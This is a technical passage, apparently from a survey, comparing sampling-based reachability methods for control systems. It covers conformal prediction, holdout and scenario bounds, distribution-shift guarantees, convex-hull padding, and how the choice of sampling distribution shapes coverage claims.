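The probability of 5/101 is an average over both the new run and all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. But an analyst usually draws one calibration set, computes one region and relies on it for every later run.

The coverage of that one region can be higher or lower than the average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that it follows a Beta distribution when the scores are continuous. If an analyst follows the standard rule and takes the fifth-largest of 100 scores, the coverage has a 43.6% probability of falling below the 95% target, although the shortfall is usually small.

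A stricter rule protects an analyst who has only one region. The threshold is the highest score left after setting aside the top k scores. Here k is the largest number for which B(k, K, ε) is at most β, and K is the number of calibration runs. With K = 100 and both ε and β equal to 0.05, k is 1, so the threshold is the second-largest score. Coverage should then fall below 95% in 3.7% of cases.

Huang and colleagues checked both rules on their linear system with five state variables. They drew 1,000 calibration sets of 100 runs each and measured the coverage of each threshold on a million test runs. Coverage fell below 95% for 44.2% of the calibration sets under the standard rule and 3.7% under the stricter rule. The figure for the stricter rule was 3.5% when they lengthened the runs from five steps to fifty.

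The stricter rule makes the region larger. With 100 calibration runs, the region's volume at the last step was 27% greater than under the standard rule, but the difference shrank to 6% with 1,000 runs and 3% with 5,000. The stricter rule also needs at least 59 runs at these values of ε and β, since with fewer even the largest score would be too low.

Average coverage suits someone who recalibrates often and cares about the long-run error rate. Huang and colleagues argue that a reachable set needs the stricter guarantee, because the analyst computes it only once.

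### How the three routes compare

All three methods use the same binomial formula. In the holdout method, the analyst counts the k runs that fall outside a fixed region and solves for ε. In the stricter form of conformal prediction, the analyst fixes ε and solves for k, the number of runs that may fall outside the region.

The second procedure is also a form of scenario optimization, in which the analyst may discard some runs to get a smaller region with a larger ε. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that ranking the scores is the same as discarding the highest ones and then solving a scenario problem whose only variable is the threshold. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) build on this to prove that, with matching parameters, conformal prediction and scenario optimization with discarding produce identical regions and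 PAC guarantees of the same form.

They then tried the scenario method and conformal prediction on an ellipsoid fitted to the Duffing oscillator, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. With 72,347 runs, the two methods produced nearly identical regions, and the scenario method discarded 3,231 runs. With 1,047 runs, the scenario method discarded only six and reduced the ellipsoid's volume, initially roughly 19.5, by 0.2. Conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2.

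The smaller conformal region is not evidence that conformal prediction is more efficient. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak set its threshold for an average coverage of 95% and chose 1,047 runs so that the actual coverage would be within five percentage points of that. The region might therefore cover only about 90% of runs, while the scenario region has a 95% guarantee. The scenario region was also larger than necessary because they used a simplified formula for the number of discarded runs. The exact binomial condition would have allowed them to discard 15 runs instead of six.

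Unlike the holdout method, conformal theory requires the analyst to choose k before seeing the calibration scores, so the analyst cannot count the violations first and then use that number in the conformal bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak remove this restriction by making the bound hold for every possible number of violations at once, which means dividing β by K+1. The resulting bound is moderately looser than the holdout bound. Over 50 trials with 1,500 runs, the average ε was 0.0280 for conformal prediction and 0.0226 for the holdout method. With 15,000 runs, the values were 0.0084 and 0.0073.

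They recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and scenario optimization for fitting and certifying a region in one step. Conformal prediction can help resize a poor region, but they find that scenario optimization with a single adjustable threshold does this with fewer runs when the aim is a PAC guarantee.

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) makes a more basic criticism, arguing that three named safety papers from 2024 misinterpreted the conformal guarantee. The mistake arises when an analyst scores unsafe runs 1 and safe runs 0, then reads the guarantee as a bound on the probability of an unsafe run. With only two possible scores, the prediction set contains either only the safe outcomes or all outcomes, and the set of all outcomes has 100% coverage but is useless. If unsafe runs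 are common, the guarantee can hold just because the method returns this useless set often enough. Coppola and Mazo instead recommend binomial confidence intervals, the approach behind the holdout method.

The conformal theorem does not estimate the probability of an unsafe run. However, for a region fixed in advance and k observed violations, the conformal formula without the repair is the same equation as the holdout formula. An analyst who wrongly used the conformal theorem may therefore have reported a valid ε, but the justification for it is the holdout argument.

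### The objection to two layers of probability

A PAC guarantee nests one probability inside another, which many engineers find hard to interpret. In the quadrotor holdout result, for instance, a new run stays in the region with probability at least 0.981, with confidence 1-10⁻⁹. Dietrich and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to object to the interpretability and soundness of such a guarantee compared with a worst-case one.

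The outer layer is easier to deal with. If the analyst fixes ε in advance, the probability that a fresh batch of samples and one new run together lead to a violation is at most ε + β. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, this bound is 0.050000001, so ignoring β makes no practical difference. Average conformal coverage also has only one layer, but it does not control the coverage of the particular region the analyst computed, and that region missed its target in 44.2% of the draws.

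The inner layer is harder to remove because it allows real violations. Some researchers have tried to remove it by enlarging the region until no run can leave it, which Dietrich and colleagues call de-randomization. This requires extra information, usually a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the final state can change when the initial state or the disturbances change. If the samples are close enough together, every possible run then ends within a known distance of a sampled one.

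Dietrich and colleagues reply that this is not worth the effort. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, for reasons given in the section on small and thin unsafe regions. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove a similar lower bound for recovering a reachable set's shape from independent samples. The extra information is also often enough to compute a sound over-approximation by conventional means. In the running example, an analyst who knows that the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step can calculate the radius of 0.995 without any runs.

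Removing only one of the two layers does not help much either. If the analyst has a Lipschitz constant, spreading the samples evenly over the initial set removes both layers with about as many runs. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that de-randomization is rarely worthwhile "whenever a sampling-based approach is deemed acceptable or necessary".

The argument is a good reason not to turn a sampled guarantee into a worst-case one, but it does not show that a sampled guarantee is good enough for a given system. The quadrotor's ε of 0.019 allows about one run in fifty to end outside the region. This may be acceptable if the drone would only drift off course over an empty field, but hardly if there are people just beyond the region's edge.

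## Positions between the worst case and a single distribution

An analyst who considers one violation in fifty runs too many can make a claim stronger than coverage under a single distribution without a proof for every disturbance. The analyst can allow more distributions, bound how far the reachable set extends beyond the samples, or assign probabilities to only some of the unknown quantities.

### The worst case as the widest family of distributions

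To bound the violation probability of R for every distribution in a family, the analyst must bound the largest violation probability in the family. If the family has only one member, this is the ordinary violation probability. If it contains every distribution over the allowed initial states and disturbance sequences, the largest violation probability is 1 when some allowed run leaves R, because one member gives that run probability 1, and 0 otherwise. For this family, even a bound of ε = 0.99 would therefore imply the worst-case claim that no allowed run leaves R.

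*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the same fact in terms of losses: the worst expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the worst loss over the set itself. If a run that leaves R has a loss of 1 and any other run has a loss of 0, the expected loss is the probability of violation, so the result also holds for violation probabilities. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes stochastic optimisation as the special case in which the family contains one distribution, and worst-case optimisation as the case in which it contains all of them.

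A broad family of distributions can still give the worst case almost no probability. In the loop that overcorrects, x(k+1) = -0.9x(k) + w(k), the state reaches 0.995 at step 50 only if the disturbance switches between -0.1 and 0.1 at every step. If the family includes every case in which the fifty disturbances are independent and identically distributed, this sequence is most likely when -0.1 and 0.1 each have probability 1/2. Even then, its probability is 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in 10¹⁵. To give the sequence a higher probability, the family must allow the disturbances to depend on each other or their distribution to change from step to step.

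### Every distribution within a given distance

A family of intermediate size contains all distributions within some distance of the one that produced the samples. One common measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the runs of one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. Suppose the disturbances in the example loop are 5% larger in service than in the simulator. Every final state then moves 5% further from 0. Under independent uniform draws, the final state is about 0.106 from 0 on average, so the two distributions of final states are about 0.005 apart.

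Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, obtain a guarantee for such a family by adding a margin δ around each run. They count a run as a violation if any run within distance δ of it leaves the region. If this stricter violation probability is at most ε under the sampling distribution, then the ordinary violation probability is at most

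ε + μ/δ

under every distribution within Wasserstein distance μ.

This is because runs from the two distributions can be paired so that partners are at most μ apart on average. If a run from the new distribution leaves the region and its partner is within δ, the partner violates the stricter rule, which has probability at most ε. If the partner is further away, the pair is more than δ apart, and such pairs make up at most a fraction μ/δ of all pairs, since otherwise the average distance would exceed μ.

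In the example loop, with the interval from -0.5 to 0.5 and a margin δ of 0.1, about 0.2% of final states lie beyond ±0.4, so ε is 0.002. For the 5% increase, μ is 0.0053 and μ/δ is 0.053, so the bound ε + μ/δ is about 5.5%. The true violation probability after the increase is well under 0.1%. The bound is much larger because it must also hold for more uneven changes of the same average size, such as one that moves about one run in nineteen by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

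Pantazis and Chong apply a theorem from *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) to compute ε from the runs used for fitting. They surround each sampled run with perturbed versions of it and fit a region that balances its size against how far the perturbed runs extend outside it. They then count the sampled runs that have a perturbed version on or outside the boundary. This count, the number of sampled runs and β determine ε. Campi and colleagues stress that the fit needs only finitely many perturbed versions of each run, while the guarantee covers all possible perturbed versions. For a fixed region, an analyst could also use the holdout method and count every fresh run that comes within δ of leaving it.

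It is hard to find a margin that makes μ/δ small without making the region huge. Pantazis and Chong tested their theorem on a loop with two state variables, 25 steps and a single tanh neuron as feedback. They fitted regions to 1,000 runs and drew 3,000 test runs from a slightly different distribution. Its initial states and disturbances had about 5% more spread, and their averages had shifted by 0.01 and 0.002 in each coordinate. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was at most μ = 0.0243 by their estimate. The share of test runs outside the regions stayed below the theoretical bound.

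Pantazis and Chong do not state the margin for this test. In their first experiment it was 0.03, and the same margin here would make μ/δ 0.81. The theorem would then allow more than four runs in five to leave the region, so staying below that bound would be weak evidence. Reducing μ/δ to 0.05 would require a margin of 0.486, about the size of the initial set in the first experiment, which extended 0.6 from the centre in one coordinate and 0.45 in the other. They acknowledge that μ/δ can become large for significantly different distributions unless the margin is adjusted.

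The worst case is much further away than these small changes. In the example loop, replacing fresh draws with one draw held for all fifty steps moves the final states by about 0.39 on average. The distribution that puts probability one on a disturbance of 0.1 at every step is 0.995 away. A probability bound below 1 that covers this distribution needs a margin of more than 0.995, which would make the region larger than the reachable set. For smaller families of distributions, the worst sequence can still occur, but only with a probability within the bound.

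### Distances that compare probabilities

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) had already used a different kind of distance to address the gap between a simulator and the real system. They train a neural network to predict simulated runs, propagate sets through it, and enlarge the result by a calibrated prediction error. They calibrate that error more strictly to allow for a change of distribution.

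One way to measure the gap between the simulator and reality is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most τ, an event with a probability of 3% in the simulator has a probability of at most 3% + τ in reality. So an analyst who wants ε = 0.05 with τ = 0.02 must calibrate the region for slightly less than 3% on simulated runs. If τ is 0.05 or more, no calibration is strict enough.

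Total variation ignores how far the runs move, which can make its bound tighter or looser. When the disturbances in the example loop grow by 5%, the total variation distance between the distributions of final states is about 0.02, which gives a tighter bound than the Wasserstein distance does. But the total variation distance between the distributions of disturbance sequences is 0.91, because fewer than one in ten of the new sequences keep all fifty disturbances within the old limits. An analyst who knows only how the disturbances changed would have to use 0.91, which is too large to give a useful bound.

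The definition Hashemi and colleagues use also assumes that both distributions have the same support, so strictly it excludes runs that the simulator cannot produce, including those with the larger disturbances in this example. For runs the simulator can produce, the guarantee still permits a fraction ε of violations, and the analyst has to supply τ.

### Padding the convex hull of the samples

A coverage claim does not say how far outside R the remaining runs can go. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, bound this distance for bounded inputs. Their algorithm has three steps:

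1. Draw M random inputs, such as initial states, from the input set.
2. Run the system for each one.
3. Take the convex hull of the final states, which is the smallest convex set containing them, and pad it by a distance η on every side.

The guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the final state can move per unit change in the input. It also requires that a random input fall within η/(2L) of any given point on the boundary of the input set with probability at least Λ. Let D be the number of balls of radius η/(2L) needed to cover that boundary. Then, with probability at least 1 - D(1-Λ)ᴹ, the padded hull contains the reachable set. The Hausdorff distance between the unpadded hull and the hull of the reachable set is then at most η, meaning that every point of either hull is within η of the other hull.

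The proof requires every ball to contain at least one sample. Any given ball is empty with probability at most (1-Λ)ᴹ, so the probability that at least one ball is empty is at most D(1-Λ)ᴹ. If none is empty, every boundary input is within η/L of a sampled one, and its final state is within η of a sampled final state.

This guarantee has a confidence parameter, β = D(1-Λ)ᴹ, but no ε. If the batch of samples was representative, the padded hull contains the final state for every allowed input, however improbable. Dietrich and colleagues call this kind of enlargement de-randomization. The guarantee is still probabilistic over the draw of samples.

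The argument has a gap, however, because the outermost final states need not come from inputs on the boundary. Suppose the input x lies between -1 and 1 and the final state is 1 - x². The inputs -1 and 1 both lead to 0, while the input 0 leads to 1. An analyst who samples only the two boundary points satisfies the stated conditions but sees only the final state 0. Unless the analyst can show that the extremes come from the boundary, the samples and the balls have to cover the whole input set, which takes more runs.

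Lew, Janson and colleagues tested the algorithm on a neural controller with two layers of five neurons, which steers a linear system with two state variables. Only the initial state was uncertain. They used 1,000 samples and a padding of 0.02, and compared the result with ReachLP, a sound set-propagation tool. After nine steps, ReachLP's sets had grown much looser than the padded hulls. They calculate that 1,400 samples on the boundary give containment with probability at least 1 - 10⁻⁴ if the Lipschitz constant is 1. They used the hull of a million samples to approximate the true reachable set, so the comparison could not reveal states that those samples missed.

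Disturbance sequences are much harder to cover than initial states. In the example loop, the input is a sequence of fifty disturbances, and the final states from two sequences differ by at most about 2.3 times the Euclidean distance between the sequences. With η = 0.1, a sampled sequence must fall within 0.022 of the worst one. If the disturbances are drawn independently and uniformly, the probability of that is about 10⁻⁷⁶, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for any feasible number of runs.

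The sampled hull can be more accurate than this formula indicates. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) criticises the bounds as "naive Lipschitz-covering arguments" that do not match empirical results, and derives other error bounds for input sets with smooth boundaries. But an analyst who relies on observed accuracy instead of a bound loses the guarantee of containment.

### Moving the samples towards the extremes

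Most random draws add nothing to the hull, so Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, use the first batch of runs to look for more extreme ones. They measure how far each run's states lie from the centre of the current hull and compute how this distance would change with the initial state, the model parameters and each disturbance. They then shift all these inputs in the direction that increases the distance, move any that have left their allowed sets back to the nearest allowed value, and run the system again. Finally, they add the new states to the old ones, which enlarges the hull.

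The example loop shows how effective this can be. Every disturbance affects the final state in the same direction, so for a run that ends above 0, a large enough shift takes all fifty disturbances to 0.1. The new run ends at 0.995, the exact edge of the reachable set. For comparison, 1,500 independent random runs would probably all end within 0.5 of 0. (Measured gains on other systems come in the section on small and thin unsafe regions.)

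The method requires bounded input sets and differentiable dynamics. A controller with ReLU neurons is not strictly differentiable, because its output has a kink wherever a neuron switches on. In a nonlinear loop, the search can also stop at a local optimum, even if a very different input sequence would take the state further.

Lew and Pavone prove that the hull of plain random samples converges to the hull of the reachable set as the number of samples goes to infinity, provided the sampling distribution gives positive probability to every open region that contains reachable states. They give no rate of convergence, so with any finite number of samples, an unknown part of the reachable set may still lie outside the sampled hull. If the reachable set is convex, the sampled hull never extends beyond it and usually covers only part of it.

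The shifted runs also cannot count towards a PAC guarantee, because they are not independent draws from the sampling distribution. An analyst can still fit a region to them and test it on fresh random runs. The shifted runs are most useful for refuting safety claims, since every sampled state is reachable. Lew and Pavone use the hulls to discard unpromising routes for a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables, but they say they cannot guarantee that the route they keep is safe.

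Some systems do not require a search for extreme disturbances. In *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023) choose a direction and simulate the system in continuous time, along with a second vector that tracks how a small push now would affect the final state in that direction. At each moment, they apply the allowed disturbance that pushes furthest along this vector. They prove that the final states from all starting directions have the same convex hull as the reachable set. The analyst then samples directions, and the number of dimensions to sample depends on the state, not on the number of time steps.

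In one dimension the only directions are up and down, so the same rule applied to the example loop gives two runs, one with a disturbance of 0.1 at every step and one with -0.1. These two runs determine the reachable set exactly. In the overcorrecting loop, the second vector changes sign at every step, so the rule produces the alternating sequence.

The theorem replaces a search over disturbance signals with a search over directions, but it requires the dynamics to be smooth and known. The basic version also requires that the disturbance can push the state in every direction and that the disturbance set has a smooth, curved boundary, like a ball. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone relax these two conditions by approximation. They also bound the error from using finitely many directions, since the hull can then omit reachable states between the sampled extremes.

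### Probabilities for some quantities and sets for others

An analyst may have good statistics on gusts but none on the steady wind. A mixed model assigns a distribution to the gusts and only a range to the steady wind. The claim is then about the highest violation probability over all steady winds in that range.

Suppose each disturbance in the example loop is the sum of a steady wind c, which can have any value between -0.05 and 0.05, and a gust, drawn independently at each step and uniform between -0.05 and 0.05. The total still lies between -0.1 and 0.1. The worst wind is 0.05 in either direction, which moves the centre of the final distribution to about 0.5 or -0.5. With that wind, the interval from -0.65 to 0.65 has a violation probability of just under 1%, and no other wind gives a higher one. The radius of 0.65 lies between 0.34 for a fully random disturbance and 0.995 for one that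 is only bounded.

In this calculation, the wind does not depend on the gusts. If an opponent could choose the wind after seeing all the gusts, the wind could reinforce extreme gusts in either direction, and the violation probability of the same interval would be about 2%. Anyone making a mixed claim therefore has to state whether the bounded quantities may depend on the random ones.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine sets and probabilities for a learned controller whose system is unknown and possibly random. They draw initial states from a distribution and train a neural network to predict the states that follow. They use recorded runs to calibrate how far the true states stray from the predictions, a distance that covers both the network's errors and the system's randomness. For each sampled initial state, they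 check that every state within the calibrated distance of the prediction is safe at every step.

Let V be the number of initial states that pass this check, out of N. Let α be the probability that a run strays further than the calibrated distance. The probability of a safe run is then at least

(V/N - √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) (1-α)(1-β).

The square root allows for the limited number of initial states. If all 1,000 initial states pass, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 0.892.

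The theorem assumes that the calibration holds for each initial state, whereas conformal prediction ordinarily guarantees only an average over initial states. Average coverage could be 95% even if the predictions always failed for one initial state in twenty and never failed for the others. The analyst can close this gap by adding the probability that the initial state fails the check to the probability that the run strays too far, since a run can be unsafe only if one of these happens. This lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.892 to about 0.890.

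This method treats both uncertain quantities, the initial state and the prediction error, as random. The calibrated set handles the error without modelling its distribution. The check is exhaustive inside the set, so it would find a thin unsafe region there that sampling could miss. The method does not cover runs whose errors exceed the calibrated distance, or initial states that fail the check or never appear in the sample.

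Cao and Coogan (2025), in *Safe and Performant Control via Efficient Overapproximation of the Reachable Set*, assign no probabilities to the initial state, which can be anywhere in a box. The disturbance is an unknown but fixed function of the state, and the analyst has lower and upper bounds on this function that hold everywhere with a chosen probability, such as 75%. Their method simulates a system with twice as many variables, whose state gives the lower and upper corners of a box. If the bounds on the disturbance hold, this box contains every state the original system can reach from anywhere in the initial box. With 75% bounds, the containment therefore holds for all initial states at once with probability at least 75%.

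This relies on a general principle, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* also describes, that a worst-case result over a set containing 95% of the probability holds in at least 95% of cases. The resulting coverage figure can be very conservative. In the earlier Gaussian example, about 4% of runs broke the bound of 0.1, so the worst-case proof implies about 96% coverage for the interval from -0.995 to 0.995. But the ends of that interval are more than 14 standard deviations of the final state away from 0, so the true coverage is almost exactly 100%. The figures differ because the 96% treats every run with even one large disturbance as a possible violation, although later disturbances and the controller nearly always bring the state back.

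Cao and Coogan use several probability levels together to plan a car's path to a goal next to an obstacle. The friction coefficient is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.6. They planned one path with the full range, another with a narrower range that contains the coefficient with 25% probability, and a third with four nested ranges whose probabilities run from 25% to 100%. They then simulated each plan 1,000 times with random friction and initial states.

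| Ranges used for planning | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% only | 580 | 0 |
| 25% only | 719 | 256 |
| 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 651 | 0 |

The path planned with four ranges reached the goal more often than the cautious one, without a collision. The planner penalizes overlap between a box and the obstacle but can accept some in exchange for progress towards the goal, even for the range that holds with certainty, so the result is not a worst-case proof. By the holdout formula, 1,000 runs without a collision give ε = 0.003 with 95% confidence, for friction and initial states drawn as in the simulation.

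## What the choice of distribution does to a coverage claim

In the path-planning example, the bound of 0.003 on the collision risk applies to a real car only if friction on real roads varies roughly as it does in the simulation. The binomial formula cannot test this, because it holds for every sampling distribution, including one that no physical system follows.

### Measurement, judgement and convention

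Some sampling distributions come from measured frequencies. For example, a drone operator with several years of wind records from the flying site can sample whole stretches of recorded wind for the simulated runs. The violation probability is then a forecast of how often the drone will leave R, as long as future wind is similar to the recorded wind.

Others come from an engineer's judgement. *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation* (Lagoa and Barmish, 2002) describes a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads whose manufactured value may be anywhere from 30 to 70. An engineer who knows the manufacturing process may be confident that small errors are more likely than large ones, and that positive and negative errors are equally likely, without being able to write down a distribution.

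A third origin is convention, which usually means a uniform distribution over the box. Dietrich and colleagues assign distributions to the initial set and the disturbance set, and in their examples these are uniform over intervals. They give no physical reason for this choice, and a comparison of statistical methods does not need one. But their ε of 0.019 describes a quadrotor whose starting position, tilt, velocities and inputs are drawn uniformly at random from a box, and few real flights begin that way.

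The choice of distribution can matter even for a very simple system. Lagoa and Barmish consider a weight on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and calculate how far a slowly oscillating force of one unit moves it on average. The average is 2.31 if the stiffness is uniform over that range and 2.00 if it follows a narrow normal distribution around the middle. The worst case, which occurs with the softest spring, is about 5 under both distributions.

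### Uniform in which coordinates?

A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates, favouring no value over another, is usually not uniform in a different set, so choosing a uniform distribution is less neutral than it seems.

Suppose a robot starts somewhere in a disc of radius 1, and any start within 0.1 of the centre is unsafe. If an analyst draws starting points uniformly by area, 1% of them are unsafe, because the unsafe disc has 0.1² = 1% of the area. If the analyst instead draws the distance from the centre and the direction uniformly, 10% are unsafe. The claim that the violation probability is at most 5% is therefore true under the first distribution and false under the second.

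More runs would not resolve the disagreement. With 1,500 runs, the analyst who samples by area would see about 15 violations and could state ε = 0.035 with β = 10⁻⁹, which is a valid PAC guarantee. The colleague who samples by distance and direction would see about 150 violations. Sampling by area is correct if people put the robot down at random spots on the floor, while sampling by distance and direction is correct if the robot drives out from the centre in a random direction and stops after a random distance. The shape of the initial set does not determine which of these happens.

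Boxes have the same problem. In the path-planning example, the friction coefficient lies between 0.1 and 0.6. If it is drawn uniformly from that range, 20% of the runs have a coefficient below 0.2. But braking distance at a given speed is inversely proportional to friction, and an analyst could just as well draw the braking distance uniformly from the corresponding range. Then 60% of the runs have a coefficient below 0.2. A worst-case claim is the same in all coordinates because the set of allowed values does not change.

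### What happens when the controller changes

Even a carefully measured distribution can become wrong when engineers replace the controller, because the controller helps determine which states the system visits. Engineers often record data with exploratory inputs before they design the controller. Huang and colleagues point out that controllers that optimise performance often operate at the limits of their inputs, which drives the state towards the boundary of the reachable set.

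They measured the effect on their linear system with five state variables, this time with Gaussian noise. For calibration, they drew the initial state uniformly from a box and drew a new input uniformly from an interval at each of the five steps. They then calibrated three kinds of sets, again with ε and β both at 0.05.

In the table below, "prediction error" is their own method, which calibrates how far each run deviates from a fitted model's prediction, given the run's actual initial state and inputs. The other two methods calibrate the states directly. "Distance to model set" uses the same model to compute the set of all predictions for the allowed initial states and inputs, and calibrates how far the true states lie outside this set. "Scaled box" uses no model and instead puts a box around the average recorded state at each step and calibrates the size of the box.

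Huang and colleagues tested the sets on 10,000 runs from each of four distributions, the original and three changed versions, and averaged the coverage over 20 calibrations. In the first changed version, runs started at the 32 corners of the initial box. In the second, a feedback controller chose the inputs from the current state. In the third, every run started at a corner and held its input at an extreme value, using the combination of corner and input that takes the noise-free state farthest from its central path.

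| Test runs | Prediction error | Distance to model set | Scaled box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as calibration | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at corners | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start, input held at an extreme | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |
| Volume of the set at the last step | 0.0036 | 0.00062 | 0.00059 |

The direct methods lost much of their coverage in these tests, even though every initial state and input was within the original limits and the noise distribution stayed the same. Huang and colleagues write that coverage drops most under the third change. That is true of the scaled box, but the distance method did worse with corner starts alone. The feedback controller hardly affected the distance method, so some controller changes are harmless, but the calibration runs do not show which.

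A example with one coordinate and one step explains the result. Suppose x starts uniformly between -1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then moves it. Only 0.4% of runs end outside the interval from -1 to 1, so direct calibration with an accepted violation probability of 5% adds no margin to the interval. If every new run starts at x = 1, half of them end outside the interval, and coverage is 50%. Calibrating the error instead considers only the noise, which exceeds 0.02 in magnitude in about 5% of runs. An interval with this margin covers more than 97% of runs that start at x = 1 and at least 95% of runs from any other starting point in the original interval.

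In five dimensions, uniform draws give even less information about corners, because only one draw in 100,000 has all five coordinates in the outermost tenth of their ranges.

The prediction-error method is thus partly a worst-case method. Its sets allow for every initial state in the box and every input in the interval, and only the noise has a distribution. This is why the sets are about six times as large by volume as those of the direct methods, or about 1.4 times as wide if the shapes were the same, and why coverage is almost 100%, well above the target. In a stricter test, Huang and colleagues measured the share of runs whose prediction error stayed within the calibrated limit, which was between 97.7% and 98.1% under all four distributions.

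The fitted model is not exact, and its error depends on the states and inputs that the new controller produces. The guarantee therefore extends to a new controller only if the analyst enlarges the sets using a bound on the model error. Huang and colleagues did not enlarge them in this experiment, and they leave estimating such a bound from data to future work. The argument also requires linear dynamics, in which noise has the same effect in every state. In a nonlinear loop, the same gust can have a larger effect in one region than in another, so a controller that steers the state into the more sensitive region changes the distribution of the errors. The nonlinear example from Huang and colleagues has no control input, so it does not test this effect.

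### A distribution built from observed extremes

In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combine measurement with convention. Their model tugboat has to avoid a model drillship in a laboratory pool, and they compute sets that predict where the drillship can be over the next 2.5 seconds. Collecting enough real runs for a useful guarantee would have taken too long, so they used about 100 real trials to make a simulator more realistic.

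In each trial, a vessel crossed the pool under random thruster commands while a motion-capture system tracked it. The researchers calculated the disturbance as the force they could not attribute to the commands or the vessel's known dynamics. They recorded the lowest and highest values of each component across all trials, separately for still water and for waves, and modeled the disturbance as uniform over the resulting box. They then simulated 1,500 runs to fit ellipsoids and another 1,500 for a holdout test. For the sets covering the whole 2.5 seconds in waves, ε ranged from 0.029 to 0.044 depending on the vessel's speed, with β = 10⁻⁹.

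Measurements set the limits of this distribution but not its shape. To justify the uniform shape, Dietrich and colleagues cite a 1957 paper by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued for choosing the distribution that assumes the least beyond what is known. For a quantity with known limits, that distribution is uniform in whatever coordinates one has chosen, so the argument does not remove the difficulty with the disc. The simulations also draw the other vessel's thruster commands uniformly from the feasible range, although a captain would not steer at random.

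The box excludes values outside the range observed in the trials. If all trials take place under the same conditions, each of 101 trials is equally likely to contain the highest value, so a new trial exceeds the highest value in 100 earlier trials with probability 1/101. It falls below the lowest with the same probability. With two components, forward and sideways, up to 4% of new trials should therefore leave the box even if the water has not changed.

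The later trials agree with this estimate. The researchers checked whether the forward and sideways disturbances stayed inside the box in 60 trials in waves, and in two trials they did not. With so few trials, the long-run share of trials outside the box could be as high as 10% at 95% confidence. The simulator never draws disturbances from outside the box, so the stated ε does not account for them. The ranking argument also does not limit how far a new record can exceed the old one.

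Dietrich and colleagues assume that the distribution does not shift between the measurements and later use. They add that a disturbance outside the box need not take the vessel outside the predicted set. This is plausible, since one large value in an otherwise ordinary run may have little effect. But they checked whether the disturbances stayed inside the box, which does not show how often the vessel's actual path left the predicted sets.

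The tugboat had no collisions in 40 encounters when it used the sets. When it used only their centres, 38% of the head-on encounters in waves ended in a collision. This is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps, but 40 encounters are too few to confirm an ε of 0.03.

### When the uniform distribution is the worst case

Control theorists also have a mathematical argument for the uniform distribution. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, looked for the distribution in a given class under which a system is least likely to perform acceptably. Sampling from that distribution gives a bound for the whole class, which is a guarantee over a family of distributions like those in the previous section. Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998), in *Worst-case properties of the uniform distribution and randomized algorithms for robustness analysis*, asked which distribution is "reasonable"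 and proved that the uniform one is optimal under two worst-case criteria.

The class of distributions that Barmish and Lagoa consider matches what the engineer knows about the capacitor. The uncertain quantities are independent, each is distributed symmetrically around its nominal value, and larger deviations are never more likely than smaller ones. If the acceptable values form a convex set that is symmetric around the nominal values, no distribution in the class gives a lower probability of acceptable performance than the uniform distribution over the full ranges.

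The proof starts from the fact that every distribution in the class is a mixture of uniform distributions over intervals of different lengths around the nominal value. The lowest probability of landing in the acceptable set must therefore come from uniform distributions. When that set is convex and symmetric, lengthening an interval never raises the probability, so the longest intervals give the lowest one.

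The example loop meets this condition. Its final state is a weighted sum of the fifty disturbances, so the sequences that keep it between -0.34 and 0.34 form a convex, symmetric set. The coverage of 99% under independent uniform draws is therefore a lower bound for every distribution in the class, including a Gaussian cut off at -0.1 and 0.1. Outside the class, the coverage can be much lower:

| Disturbance | Assumption that fails | Coverage of -0.34 to 0.34 |
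|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform from -0.1 to 0.1 | None | 99% |
| Independent, -0.1 or 0.1 with equal probability | Larger deviations are no likelier | 86% |
| One uniform draw held for the whole run | Independence | 34% |
| Independent, uniform from 0 to 0.1 | Symmetry around 0 | Less than 1% |

The condition on the acceptable set can also fail. Lagoa and Barmish examine an electrical circuit with two uncertain capacitors, whose output voltage must stay below a limit. If both capacitances are uniformly distributed over their full ranges, the circuit meets the limit with probability 69%. If they are uniformly distributed over a certain narrower range around their nominal values, the probability is only 49%. In this circuit, failures are more common near the nominal values, so a more accurate manufacturing process can produce more bad circuits.

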